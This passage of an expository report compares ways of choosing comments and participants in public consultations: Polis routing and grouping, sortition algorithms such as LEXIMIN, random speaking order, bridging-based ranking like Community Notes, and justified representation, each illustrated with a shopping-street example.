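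**Opinion groups.** Polis sorts participants into two to five opinion groups, which some facilitators use to rank comments. Three-quarters of the conversations had two groups. Polis always forms at least two, so it divides participants even if they broadly agree. It also leaves out most people with fewer than seven votes, and a quarter of all participants cast fewer than seven in their first session.

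Gelauff could not reproduce the reported groups from the published data. Polis starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the final groups depend on the order in which votes and moderation decisions arrived, and the data contain only the final state. When he recalculated from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched in 70 of 112 conversations, rose in 33 and fell in nine. He doesn't claim that the new group counts are better, but a headline such as "the public is split into two camps" may be partly a result of how the software calculates groups.

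From March 2025 to July 2026, a software error in Polis gave every comment the same priority. Polis had also done this on purpose until January 2018. Gelauff suggests that the error could serve as a natural experiment, since comparing conversations from before and during it might show how the priority formula affects the results. He has not made that comparison.

Of the comments in his data with at least ten votes from people other than their author, 82% drew more agreement than disagreement. The formula could have caused this by showing unpopular comments too rarely for them to collect ten votes, but then the figure should change a lot with the minimum number of votes. It only rises from 80% with a minimum of one vote to 84% with a minimum of fifty, so most of the agreement probably arises because people tend to write things that others accept.

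The study is observational, so it can't establish what caused these patterns. It covers only conversations with public data, and one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119. Gelauff had to use the votes to infer when comments were available. The 121 to 1 ratio is a calculation from the source code, and nobody has yet measured how many comments lost their audience because of it.

### Design choices for an AI router

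Polis's formula uses only votes, not the text of the comments. A language model could read each comment, recognise near-duplicates and predict who would learn something from it, but its choices would be harder to check. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, argue that someone who suspects such a system of neglecting their side has no way to prove it. In a binding public process, they would allow only published rules whose results anyone can recalculate, even if an opaque system chose better comments. A convener who finds this too strict can still let a language model choose comments within set limits.

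**Minimum exposure** means guaranteeing each comment a certain number of viewers before its votes can count against it. Bandit researchers usually define the guarantee as a share of all showings. *Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) extends it from single options to groups, and warns that one member can receive a group's whole share. Showing only b1 could satisfy a guarantee for the traders' comments as a group, so each comment needs its own guarantee.

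Velez kept every topic's chance of selection at 1% or more. But guaranteeing each comment a 1% share is impossible with more than 100 comments, and Bowling Green had 3,940. Guaranteeing each comment a fixed number of viewers works better. Thirty viewers per comment would have taken about 12% of Bowling Green's million responses. In a conversation with 128 comments and 10,449 votes, the medians in Gelauff's data, it would take 37% of the votes, which is a substantial share.

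If 18% of a large public supports a comment, the chance that thirty randomly chosen viewers include no supporter is below one in 300. If only 2% support it, that chance is more than half. Minimum exposure can therefore stop three early passes from burying c1, but it can't reliably find support for very rare concerns. There may also be too few participants left to see comments that arrive on the last day. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* suggests a deadline for submissions, which some Polis conversations have used.

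That arithmetic holds only with **random assignment**. If the AI picks the thirty viewers, it may pick people it expects to be interested, and their votes will be weak evidence of what everyone else thinks. The convener can reserve some of the comments each person sees for a random draw and let the AI choose the rest. The draw should be separate for each person. Janssens and Van De Putte found that two participation platforms, Decidim and Parta, list proposals in random order by default. Go Vocal's random option gives everyone the same order for a day, so the proposals listed first that day get most of the attention.

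Random selection is also hard for an AI router to beat. Syed and colleagues ran about 17,000 simulated polls to test a published rule that selects comments based on endorsements and links between arguments. When every comment gave a real reason, the rule's selections covered no more of the available reasons than random selections did. The rule did put the reasons nearer the top of the list, and it covered more of them when some comments gave no reason. But it could not show a new comment that had no endorsements and no link to an endorsed comment, so the simulation also needed some random selection. The voters were software agents, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to people.

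**A log of what each person saw** makes it possible to check the other two guarantees. It should record each comment shown, when and in what position it appeared, its probability of selection at that moment, and the version of the rule in use. Gelauff recommends that platforms keep the probabilities in particular, because analysts can use them to correct for uneven exposure. Suppose an AI router shows c1 to half of the disabled residents and a tenth of everyone else. On average, 14 people will see it and 5.8 will approve, an approval rate of 41%. Velez's method divides each response by its probability of selection, so a response from someone with a 10% chance of seeing the comment counts ten times and one from someone with a 50% chance counts twice. This recovers the true approval rate of 18%. The correction works only if everyone had some chance of seeing the comment, and it becomes unreliable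 when some of the chances are tiny.

Conveners can replace names in the log with random codes before publishing it, although a long voting record might still identify someone in a small town. Polis's public data include no such log. Gelauff would have to establish which conversations the routing error affected before he could use the error as an experiment.

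## Sortition: choosing people or comments by lottery

Upvoting and routing both depend on how earlier participants voted. A lottery needs no votes, so a convener can run one before anyone speaks. Political theorists call this way of choosing people sortition, and citizens' assemblies rely on it, usually with quotas for known groups. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) reports that in 2024 and 2025 organisers used the free website Panelot to draw the members of 1,071 assemblies.

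A facilitator can also use a lottery to decide who speaks next or which comments to show. These two uses rest on different arguments, each of which has a weak point.

One argument for choosing participants by lottery starts from the premise that everyone affected by a decision has an equal claim to help make it. There isn't room for everyone, and when people have equal claims to something they can't all have, the fair solution is to give them equal chances of getting it. The doubtful premise is that everyone's claim is equal. A resident who can't reach the shops without a car has more at stake in a decision about car access than a neighbour who walks there. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, a philosophy paper, argues that people with stronger claims may object to an equal chance because it fails to show equal respect for their claims.

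Choosing the next speaker by lottery is meant to stop an organised group from taking over. Any predictable order rewards people who can exploit it, for example by queuing early, and organised groups are better at this than individuals. Queuing early doesn't help in a random draw, but a group can still enter more names. If 30 of the 50 people who sign up belong to one campaign, they will get 60% of the speaking slots on average, even if the draw is fair.

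**Which comments to show.** A facilitator who picks the best comments may favour one side, perhaps without noticing, whereas a draw involves no judgement of merit. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) cites the philosophers Dowlen and Stone, who value lotteries for keeping improper reasons out of choices between equally acceptable options. But some comments are unacceptable because they are abusive or off topic, and removing them before the draw requires the kind of judgement that the lottery was supposed to avoid.

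### How often chance leaves a group out

Suppose the town draws 8 of the 100 people on the shopping street to discuss the closure. The first person drawn is not one of the 10 disabled residents with probability 90/100, the second with probability 89/99, and so on. Multiplying the eight fractions gives about a 42% chance that the draw includes no disabled residents. The town would have to draw 25 people to get that chance below 5%.

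In a large population, a group with share s is absent from a random panel of k people with probability (1 − s)^k.

| Group's share of the population | Panel of 20 | Panel of 40 | Panel of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | 1.5% | almost never |

The middle column matters most in practice. Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens’ Assemblies*, found that assemblies and similar bodies in the OECD's database had a median of 40 participants, and that three-quarters had fewer than 78. Chance can also distort a majority's share of the panel. If 60% of the public supports a policy, support in a random panel of 40 will usually fall between 45% and 75%.

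### Quotas and volunteers

Organisers typically invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who volunteer, but most people decline. Spada and Peixoto put the median acceptance rate at 4% among the cases that report one. Volunteers tend to be older and more educated than the public, so a plain draw from among them would produce a panel with the same skew.

Stratified quotas correct for this by requiring a certain number of panel members from each known group, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. They can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If people who dislike public meetings stay away, the panel will lack them even if it has the right number of women and graduates. Spada and Peixoto add that the lists organisers use for invitations may omit immigrants and homeless people, who then have no chance of being selected.

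Quotas also conflict with equal chances. Suppose 40 people from the street volunteer for a panel of ten: 30 residents, nine traders and one disabled resident. A plain draw would give each a 25% chance, so it would leave out the disabled volunteer three times in four. The town therefore requires five or six residents, three or four traders, and one disabled resident, which guarantees the disabled volunteer a place. If the panel always has six residents and three traders, each resident has a 20% chance and each trader 33%. With five residents and four traders, each resident's chance would drop to 17%.

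Real quotas overlap, because a young woman from the north counts towards three of them at once, and even finding a valid panel can be hard. Older software added people one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to break a quota later. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, showed that this left some volunteers with almost no chance, and proposed an algorithm called LEXIMIN. It works in four steps:

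1. Find a few panels that meet all the quotas.
2. Work out how likely each of these panels should be so that the volunteer with the lowest chance has as high a chance as possible. Break ties by raising the second-lowest chance, then the third-lowest, and so on.
3. Search for another valid panel that would make the chances more equal. Add it and repeat the second step, until no new panel helps.
4. Draw one panel using the resulting probabilities.

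On the street, LEXIMIN would always choose six residents and three traders, because that gives the residents, who have the lowest chance of selection, the highest chance possible for them. Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the Sortition Foundation's earlier software on data from ten real assemblies. In one of them, 312 volunteers competed for 35 places, an average chance of 11.2%. The old software gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.32% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 6.7%. The old software had the same problem in nine of the ten assemblies, and tended to give low chances to people with several characteristics that were common among the volunteers.

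Organisers can make such a draw easy to check. For an assembly in Michigan, the organisers converted LEXIMIN's result into 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines drew the three digits in public. Each volunteer could see how many of the 1,000 panels they were on.

A less obvious drawback of LEXIMIN is that it may draw from only a small number of different panels. de Azevedo and Gölz propose making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. They tested this on data from 86 real lotteries by ignoring one set of quotas, such as age, and checking how often the panels would have met those quotas anyway. In many cases none of LEXIMIN's panels would have, while their method always had some chance of drawing one that did. Their method gives up some equality in return. Across 47 of the lotteries, the least likely volunteer's chance of being selected averaged 3.4% under their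 method and 8.0% under LEXIMIN. A convener who worries most about excluding individual volunteers should probably prefer LEXIMIN, while one who worries about groups that the quotas overlook has a reason to prefer the alternative.

Volunteers can also lie. If one of the 30 residents on the street falsely claims a disability, two people will compete for the place reserved for a disabled resident, and the liar's chance will rise from 20% to 50%. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) warns that under some algorithms a well-chosen lie can make selection certain. Dropouts are a more ordinary problem. If a group's only member on the panel stops coming, the group is no longer represented. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) presents a method that aims to keep panels representative after some people leave.

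### Categories chosen in advance

A quota protects only the groups the organisers thought of. Opinions vary with age, education and region, so quotas on these might also produce a representative mix of opinions. Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* with 1,151 UK survey respondents. They drew 250 panels of 40 under each of several rules and compared each panel's levels of concern about climate change with those of all respondents.

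With a plain lottery, an average of about 3.8 of the 40 seats would have had to go to people with a different level of climate concern for the panel to match. Quotas on seven demographic characteristics left the average at 3.8, and adding quotas on party support lowered it only to 3.6. A quota on climate concern itself lowered it to 1.4. The respondents didn't perfectly represent the public, but that doesn't affect the comparison between rules.

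The result matters for minority concerns because people in different demographic groups often share them. Eight of the 18 people who approve of c1, the comment about car access, are traders, and a quota for disabled residents does not help include them.

Organisers could respond by adding quotas on opinions about the topic, but they would need to know how opinion divides in the whole population and trust volunteers to report their views honestly. Such quotas also cover only concerns that someone has already identified, and one purpose of a consultation is to discover others. Organisers also cannot set a quota for every combination of characteristics, because there are too many. Kalaycı and Micha (2026) point out in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* that six characteristics with three values each make more than 700 groups.

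Asking the public which characteristics matter doesn't settle the question either. Kalayci and colleagues also asked people which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Party and climate concern counted most, and disability status was among the characteristics that counted least. But these results are averaged over all respondents, most of whom presumably have no disability, so they show little about how much a disabled member matters to disabled people.

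Permanent assemblies, which replace their members regularly, can give small groups seats in turn. Kalaycı and Micha give the example of a population in which one group makes up half, another a quarter, and two others an eighth each. On a panel of four, the largest group gets two seats, the next gets one, and the two smallest can alternate in the last seat. This is fair over time, but if the panels discuss different subjects, a group may get its seat when the subject hardly concerns it. For example, disabled residents would gain little from a seat on next year's panel if it is about libraries.

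### One seat among many

When the town draws eight people from the street, there is a 40% chance that exactly one will be a disabled resident. That person can't speak for all ten disabled residents, since a wheelchair user may want parking spaces by the door while someone with a heart condition might be happy with a shuttle bus. European Alternatives, a civil society organisation, describes a similar problem when an assembly has a single Indigenous member, who may become a token and feel pressure to represent a whole community's experience. It suggests letting such members consult their communities before each session.

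Proportional seats can also leave a small group with too few members to feel able to speak up. A group that makes up 5% of the population gets two seats on a panel of 40, and those two people may not want to contradict the other 38. **Oversampling** means giving a group more seats than its share of the population. FIDE's *Including the underrepresented* gives the example of Climate Assembly UK, which reserved extra seats for people from Northern Ireland.

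Oversampling a small group causes a problem when the panel votes. If disabled residents are a tenth of the street but get three of the ten seats, they have 30% of the votes. Organisers could give each of those votes less weight, but then panel members would no longer be equal. Oversampling is easier to defend when a panel only gathers arguments or decides what a larger group should discuss, because the extra members can then add reasons without adding votes to the final decision.

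Even several seats don't guarantee influence, since more confident people may dominate the discussion. CORDIS's *Wie echte Inklusion in Bürgerversammlungen Realität wird* (2026) describes a policy brief warning that even diverse assemblies can reinforce existing inequalities. The brief comes from EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded research project that is testing several remedies. Lopes's *EU-CIEMBLY Project* reports that a pilot in Colchester, England, in early 2026 involved local communities in designing the assembly, and that a second pilot, in Cyprus, changed how organisers recruited people and chose the content. The third, scheduled for November 2026, was to bring together people from across Europe who are deeply affected by housing problems.

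Researchers call a **separate meeting** of this kind enclave deliberation. It lets people compare experiences without first having to convince others that a problem exists. *More than our experiences* (Cummins, 2023) describes one that the research organisation NatCen held in 2023 for the housing charity Shelter. There, 75 people with experience of housing problems discussed which policies Shelter should prioritise. Separate meetings can also remove practical barriers such as language. *Include the marginalised*, from the Free University of Bozen-Bolzano, reports that randomly selected newcomers to Berlin used Arabic, Farsi, Ukrainian, German and English to discuss the same questions as the city's 2022 climate assembly.

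The main risk is that the larger assembly will ignore what a separate meeting produces. People in the separate meeting may also reinforce one another's views without hearing the objections that others would raise. Holding that meeting first and giving its conclusions a fixed place on the main agenda reduces both risks. In the street example, the ten disabled residents could agree on the access they need, then present it to the traders and other residents. Spada and Peixoto favour this more modest aim. They think organisers should try to correct specific failures of inclusion and stop claiming that a few dozen people represent everyone.

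### Random speaking order

The first person to speak in a group may influence the result more than the others. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier studies of group decisions that found this effect, but suggests that people who have already formed an opinion, as peer reviewers have, may be harder to sway. In the simulations in *Dynamical Networks of Influence in Small Group Discussions* (2018), early speakers had more influence on the discussion, but late speakers made a better impression because they could use what others had said.

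Speaking order can matter between language models as well. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports that in debates between one strong model and two weaker ones, the strong model's influence on the final answer was 21 percentage points higher when it spoke first than when it spoke last. The effect may not always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested every speaking order of a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent. Early in the debate, attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan had spoken first, but by the closing remarks the order made little difference.

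Drawing the speaking order at random gives everyone the same chance of having the first speaker's advantage, but in a single discussion one side still benefits by luck. A facilitator can spread the advantage by drawing a new order for each agenda item, and can probably reduce it by asking everyone to write down their view before anyone speaks.

City councils have tried several versions of the speaking lottery. Boulder, Colorado, draws 20 people to speak in random order for up to two minutes each. The City of Boulder's *Content-neutral changes aim to address meeting disruptions* says anyone who loses their turn because time runs out gets priority if they sign up for the next meeting.

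In Eugene, Oregon, as many as 50 people were signing up for a 90-minute public comment session that has room for at most 45 two-minute speeches. Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *Eugene City Council prioritizes new speakers during public comment* (2026) reports that the council had been shuffling the whole list, but voted 6–1 to give priority to people who hadn't spoken at the previous meeting. Supporters wanted to hear new points of view and worried that others were giving up. The one opponent, Matt Keating, said people come back because the council hasn't acted, and that repetition doesn't make their message less relevant. He has a point, since a small group with an unsolved problem has few new people to send, while a large campaign can send different members each time.

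Denver INC's *Public Hearings Handout 2016* (2016) describes Denver hearings at which officials sorted speakers' cards into "support" and "oppose" and drew at random from each pile in turn. If 40 people support a proposal, five oppose it and there is time for ten speakers, all five opponents get to speak, while each supporter has a one-in-eight chance. This protects the smaller side, but it does less for someone whose concern fits neither pile, such as a disabled resident who would accept a street closure if cars could still reach their door.

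### Random comments as a benchmark

A facilitator can also fill the slate by lottery, but random slates are probably more useful as a baseline for testing other rules. If a complicated rule does no better than a random slate, there is little reason to accept its extra work or opacity. The test requires a measure of success, such as the number of people who approve of at least one comment on the slate.

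On the shopping street, three comments drawn at random from the sixteen would average at least 72 out of 100, compared with 55 for upvoting and 100 for the slate of a1, b1 and c1. But upvoting does better on total approvals, with 165 compared with an average of about 144 for a random slate. Because the result depends on the measure, conveners should choose the measure before they see the results. They should also compare a rule with many random slates, perhaps 1,000, since any single draw may be unusually good or bad.

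Drawing comments by lottery rewards whoever writes the most. With three places on the slate, c1 has a 19% chance of being chosen. If the residents wrote 100 comments instead of ten, that chance would fall below 3%, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

The facilitator can avoid this by drawing three people and taking from each a comment they approve of. The chance that at least one of the three is a disabled resident, who can only choose c1, is 27%, and extra comments from the residents don't change that chance. Drawing people is therefore a harder benchmark to manipulate than drawing comments, but it would still leave c1 off the slate more often than not.

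## Bridging: favouring what opposing groups both accept

Bridging-based ranking puts comments first when they have support from groups that usually disagree. It takes account of who approves of a comment as well as how many people do, whereas upvoting only counts approvals and a lottery ignores them.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe the aim of bridging as increasing "mutual understanding and trust across divides". A facilitator can't measure trust comment by comment, so most bridging systems use a substitute that Ovadya and Thorburn call diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. An early example was YourView, an Australian policy forum where participants gained credibility when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments.

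Bridging differs from popularity because a comment can have majority support without a single supporter on the other side, as the residents' ten comments do. It also differs from compromise in the usual sense, because nobody has to move towards the centre, and people on opposite sides may approve of the same comment for different reasons. The score doesn't depend on tone, so a blunt comment that both camps like ranks above a courteous one that only one camp likes. Bridging is also different from showing people more material from the other side, which made division worse in research that Ovadya and Thorburn cite.

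### Three ways to calculate it

The simplest version is **maximin approval**, a comment's approval rate in the group that likes it least:

maximin approval = the smallest value, across all groups g, of A_g / n_g

Here A_g is the number of people in group g who approve and n_g is the group's size. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) gives an example with two statements. The first has approval from 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans, so it scores 0.10. The second has approval from 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans, so it scores 0.30 and wins. If the parties are the same size, the winner has 32.5% approval overall and the loser has 45%. Because the formula uses rates, a group of ten counts as much as a group of a thousand.

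Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates together. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula:

Polis score = the product, across all groups g, of (A_g + 1) / (S_g + 2)

S_g is the number of people in the group who voted on the comment, and the added 1 and 2 are the same smoothing Polis uses in routing. Unlike a minimum, which depends only on the lowest rate, a product depends on every group's rate.

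The third version comes from **Community Notes**, a feature of the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and rate one another's notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Nobody assigns the raters to groups. Instead, a statistical model looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

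- μ is the general level of ratings.
- i_u is how generous rater u tends to be.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the model works out from who agrees with whom.
- i_n is the note's score, the part of its ratings that the other terms don't explain.

A simplified example shows what the viewpoint term removes. It omits μ and the raters' generosity, and has two camps equally far from the middle of the scale. A note appeals to 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second. If 90 of its 100 raters come from the first camp, 82% of its ratings are favourable. The model attributes the gap between the camps to viewpoint, so the note scores about 0.50, the rating the model predicts for someone in the middle. A note that appeals to 70% of each camp scores 0.70 whichever camp supplies most of the raters.

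This is closer to an average of the two camps than to a minimum, but X also limits how far a displayed note can lean to one side. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), a note needs an i_n of at least 0.40 and an f_n between −0.5 and 0.5 to be displayed, among other conditions. The model also pulls scores towards zero, as if every note had about nine extra ratings of 0. A note with ten ratings therefore needs them to average about 0.76 after the other terms are subtracted, while one with a hundred needs about 0.44. Oddly, a favourable rating from someone on the note's own side can lower its score.

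### Bridging on the shopping street

Suppose the facilitator puts the 55 residents in one group and the other 45 people, the traders and the disabled residents, in another. The last column shows the Polis score if the disabled residents count as a third group.

| Comment | Residents | Other 45 | Maximin approval | Polis score | Polis score, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to a10, each | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.021 | 0.002 |
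| b1 to b3, each | 0% | 78% | 0 | 0.013 | 0.001 |
| x | 49% | 47% | 0.47 | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| y | 40% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| c1 | 0% | 40% | 0 | 0.007 | 0.004 |

With two places on the slate, maximin approval chooses comments x and y, which came twelfth and eleventh under upvoting. Both have support on each side, though neither has the approval of half the town. The other fourteen comments all score 0, so a tie-break would fill any third place. The Polis score puts y first instead of x, because y's lead among the other 45 people outweighs its lower approval among residents.

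Neither version helps c1, the comment about car access, because none of the 55 residents supports it. Making the disabled residents a third group doesn't help c1 under maximin approval either. None of the disabled residents approves of x or y, so both also fall to 0 and all the comments tie. The disabled residents can now veto other comments, but that doesn't secure c1 a place on the slate.

With three groups, the Polis score lifts c1 from last place to third, but only because the formula counts zero approvals from 55 residents as an approval rate of 1/57 instead of 0. Without this smoothing, all sixteen comments would be tied here too.

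### What Community Notes has achieved

Notes that appear on posts seem to work. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimated how posts would have spread without their notes, and found that notes reduced views, reposts, likes and replies, especially when they appeared early. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the feature, give the estimated reduction in reposts as 46%. They also cite a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But these results cover only the notes that appeared, and another selection rule might have chosen many of the same ones.

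A 2022 rule change allows a more direct comparison. Until 28 February that year, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so, whoever they were. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the eight months before bridging replaced this rule with the seven months after, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. A measure of how cleanly contributors split into two opposing camps fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of all interactions. The pattern held when the later data included only people who had also taken part in the earlier period.

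It is less clear that the notes got better. Ten independent evaluators judged 160 notes, half from each period, and gave the later ones a higher average score (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The new rule also gave fewer notes a verdict. Bertani and colleagues can't rule out other causes, because the platform and its contributors were changing at the same time. The extra negativity, for example, may have come from newcomers who had to build up a rating record before they could write notes, since pointing out a flaw takes less work than checking that a note's sources support it.

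The main drawback of bridging on X is that most notes never appear. Laprevotte reports that about 9% do, on average 26 hours after the post, and that Meta's version displays 6%. By the time a note appears, roughly 80% of the post's engagement has typically happened. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024 and found that 30.2% of the displayed ones later disappeared.

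Part of this drawback comes from X's caution about small numbers of ratings, which a bridging system could relax. Laprevotte tested an alternative rule on 857,256 past notes. The rule displays a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already displayed. This added 35,945 notes, and a sample of raters found them about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule displayed.

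AI now writes many of the notes, though people still rate them. Miller and colleagues report that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes displayed in June 2026. To save raters' time, its software predicts which posts are likely to get a displayed note, and in the largest feed it passed only 17% of posts on to the writing stage. A bridging rule can therefore affect which comments get written at all. A facilitator that used AI to draft comments this way might avoid the subjects on which people disagree most.

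### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Konya and colleagues used bridging in a much harder setting, during the war in Gaza, between April and July 2024. Their three groups were Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel, who had their own group because they may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians. Each group first held its own dialogue, and around 120 people then took part in a joint one.

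After participants had written statements and voted on a sample of them, the organisers made one list of statements whose maximin approval, including predicted votes, passed a threshold, and a second list using the Community Notes model. They added the second list because, when a maximin score covers many groups, such as age bands and levels of religiosity, one wrong prediction about one group can eliminate a good statement. A language model condensed the combined lists into a few clearly worded statements, and reviewers from all sides checked them. Everyone then voted on the final versions, with no predicted votes.

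The organisers published ten joint statements. Five were demands to world leaders, and each had at least 90% agreement in every group. An immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages ranked first. The other five were messages to people in the region. In the least favourable group, agreement with these ranged from 84%, for ending the occupation and settlement expansion, to 96%, for recognising both peoples' right to self-determination.

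These striking figures don't show what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept, because the participants were peacebuilders who had chosen to take part. Konya and colleagues published only some of the results. They also had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether ranking by total approval would have produced similar statements.

Discussion probably mattered as well. The Israeli Jewish group had listed justifying the 7 October attack as something they would not accept from the other side. When a small group of Israelis and Palestinians reviewed the list, some worried that this would rule out any explanation of why the attack happened. They agreed that explaining its causes was acceptable but claiming it was morally right was not, a distinction that ranking existing statements could not have produced.

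### Minority concerns and vetoes

A bridging rule can fail to distinguish a neglected need from a selfish demand, since both may have support in only one group. Hafid and colleagues warn that consensus-seeking rules can erase minority voices, although in their tests bridging left fewer people unrepresented than upvoting did.

Defenders can reply that residents might come to support car access once they heard why some people need it. But even if all 55 residents did, c1 would score only 0.40 with two groups, the same as comment y, because 27 of the traders still wouldn't approve. The residents would also have to hear the argument first, but c1 is not on the slate.

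The veto is partly deliberate. The Computational Democracy Project designed the Polis score so that one small group, united in opposition, can stop larger groups from getting their way, which can protect minorities. Ovadya and Thorburn point out that people on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged group, and a rule that considered only those two groups would treat the prejudice as common ground. If the disadvantaged group counts separately, its members can block comments that express the prejudice.

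However, a group that benefits from the problem under discussion gets the same veto. A small group's rate is also volatile, because one person in a group of ten moves it by ten percentage points. Organised blocking is another risk. Laprevotte cites simulations in which a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes.

A facilitator can remove the veto by averaging the groups' approval rates, as Konya and colleagues did when they ranked their final statements by priority. In the street example, averaging across three groups (residents, traders and disabled residents) would put c1 first with 0.41, just ahead of y with 0.39. But c1 would win because the formula gives a group of ten as much weight as a group of 55, and the residents could fairly object that none of them supports it.

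### Who draws the groups

If the facilitator divided the same 100 people by odd and even birthdates, each half would probably contain a similar mix of residents and traders. Each of the residents' ten comments would then score around 0.55, and the ranking would be much the same as under upvoting. Bridging produces a different ranking from upvoting only when the groups reflect a real disagreement, and someone has to decide which disagreement matters.

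Conveners can name the groups in advance, but Hafid and colleagues note that this requires sensitive information, such as people's political leanings, and that the results depend on the quality of that information. Polis doesn't need it because it groups people by their votes, but these groups are hard to reproduce, and The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the score can vary significantly depending on the groups.

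The Community Notes model works without groups, but it places everyone on a single scale. On the street, that scale would mostly separate residents from traders, so a concern specific to disabled residents might barely affect it. Revel and Pénigaud also suspect that the model's fitting procedure pushes raters towards opposite ends of the scale even when their ratings show no such split.

Naming the groups before anyone votes would at least stop a convener from choosing the division that gives a convenient result. The facilitator can also score the comments under several plausible divisions. Comments that do well under all of them can much more safely be called common ground.

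### Bland winners and hidden conflict

People agree more easily on vague statements than on specific ones. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that bridging could mainly promote things like cat videos. Konya and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards "anodyne" statements, and their results show some sign of it. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity had 93% agreement in the least favourable group, compared with 84% for the more specific demand about the occupation. But 84% is still high for such a contentious demand, so bridging doesn't have to produce platitudes. Asking participants for concrete proposals probably helps.

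The winning comment may also have very little support. Revel and Pénigaud imagine 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans who agree on nothing across party lines, except that one Democrat and one Republican share a couple of positions. Those positions would come first with 1% approval in each party. A minimum score, like the threshold that Konya and colleagues used, prevents this. Facilitators should also be careful how they describe the winner, because it may not have majority approval. Comment x comes first in the street example, though less than half of each group approves of it.

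Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, makes the more basic objection that a pattern in votes is not an agreement people have reached by talking. She describes a Dutch civic association that gave up Polis after one trial because its leader saw no connection between the statements the software had labelled as consensus. This is one group's experience, and Connor otherwise relies mostly on media coverage and the developers' public statements.

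Ordinary facilitation can have the same fault. Schritt (2025) observed six citizens' assemblies and similar bodies, and calls them "consensus machines" in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*. Participants put ideas on cards, which were grouped and voted on, and after several rounds mostly centrist positions remained. Moderators under time pressure cut discussions short to get something written down. Schritt argues that governments can then present the result as the people's voice.

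Ovadya and Thorburn reply that bridging is meant to make conflict more productive, not to eliminate it. They also accept that it may be wrong to bridge some divides, for instance when a group doesn't respect human rights. Whether a particular consultation hides conflict depends largely on what the facilitator reports. A convener who publishes the comments that unite Polis's groups but not the ones that divide them gives a misleading picture.

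### Choosing when to use it

Bridging is a good choice when the result has to work for people on several sides, as with a joint statement, an opening topic for people who distrust each other, or a correction that everyone on a platform will see. A comment that only one side accepts is unsuitable for these purposes, however many people like it.

Bridging is a poor way of finding problems. A problem may affect only a few people, and others can't confirm something they haven't experienced. If one tenant reports a smell of gas, the silence of tenants on other floors is no reason to ignore the report. Even when others could check a claim, they may not bother. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) examined 2,250 posts on X and found that posts that were harder to fact-check were less likely to have a Community Note displayed. A low bridging score can therefore mean that a comment is divisive or that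 few people knew enough to support it.

A facilitator can handle problems and solutions separately. The town could first collect problems under a rule that doesn't require support from several groups, which would give c1 a chance to be heard. It could then ask everyone for solutions and use bridging to rank them. Residents who reject general car access might accept letting permit holders drive to the shops before 11 a.m.

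## Giving each sizeable group a share of the slate

A rule for collecting problems should give c1, the comment about car access, a chance of a place without giving a place to every comment that only one person likes. Proportional representation aims for a similar balance in elections, where a party with a tenth of the vote gets about a tenth of the seats and a party with hardly any votes gets none. The same idea applies to comments because filling a slate is like electing a committee. If n participants share the k places equally, each place belongs to n/k of them. With 100 people on the shopping street and five places, that is 20 people per place.

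### Justified representation

Election theorists have turned this idea into a guarantee called **justified representation (JR)**, which Revel and colleagues apply to comments. A group of participants is cohesive if all its members approve of the same comment. With n participants, a slate of k comments satisfies JR if every cohesive group of at least n/k participants includes someone who approves of a comment on the slate.

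A slate is easy to check. It fails if any comment has n/k or more approvals among the people who approve of nothing on the slate. Upvoting's slate of five residents' comments fails because 45 people approve of none of them, and 35 of those 45 approve of b1, when 20 would be enough to fail it.

The groups in this definition come from the votes, so nobody has to record who is a trader or who has a disability. Revel and colleagues add that the relevant groups can change with the subject. For example, people divide differently over a city budget than over a basketball game.

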